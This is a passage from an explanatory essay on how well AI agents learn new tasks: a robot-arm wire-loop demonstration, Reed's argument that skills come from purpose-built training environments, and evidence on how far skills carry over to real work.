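There are early signs of this in the physical world too. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) connected two coding agents to a robot arm holding a metal loop, which the agents had to move along a bent wire without touching it. Each agent had eight attempts in a row, and both made more progress in later attempts. The demonstration used one task and one robot, and it didn't test whether the agents were as good as people. Still, eight attempts is very little practice compared with CyberRunner's five hours.

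Reed would reply that the practice happened earlier. AI companies now train models in many purpose-built environments, and Reed cites one supplier's account of an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single weakness. A model trained this way doesn't need a simulator for a new task that is similar enough to those it trained on, but people still had to build the training environments.

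The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well skills carry over to tasks that nobody can score or repeat. Liu and colleagues' buyer kept much of its advantage against a stronger seller that it had never met, although it closed fewer deals. METR's results on designing evaluations also improved within a year, despite the lack of an automatic score. In Naam's comparison, however, progress on benchmarks has carried over only partly to real work. Reed argues that AI will have to learn much of such work by doing it, no faster than customers, voters and opponents respond, but doesn't claim that AI will never master it.
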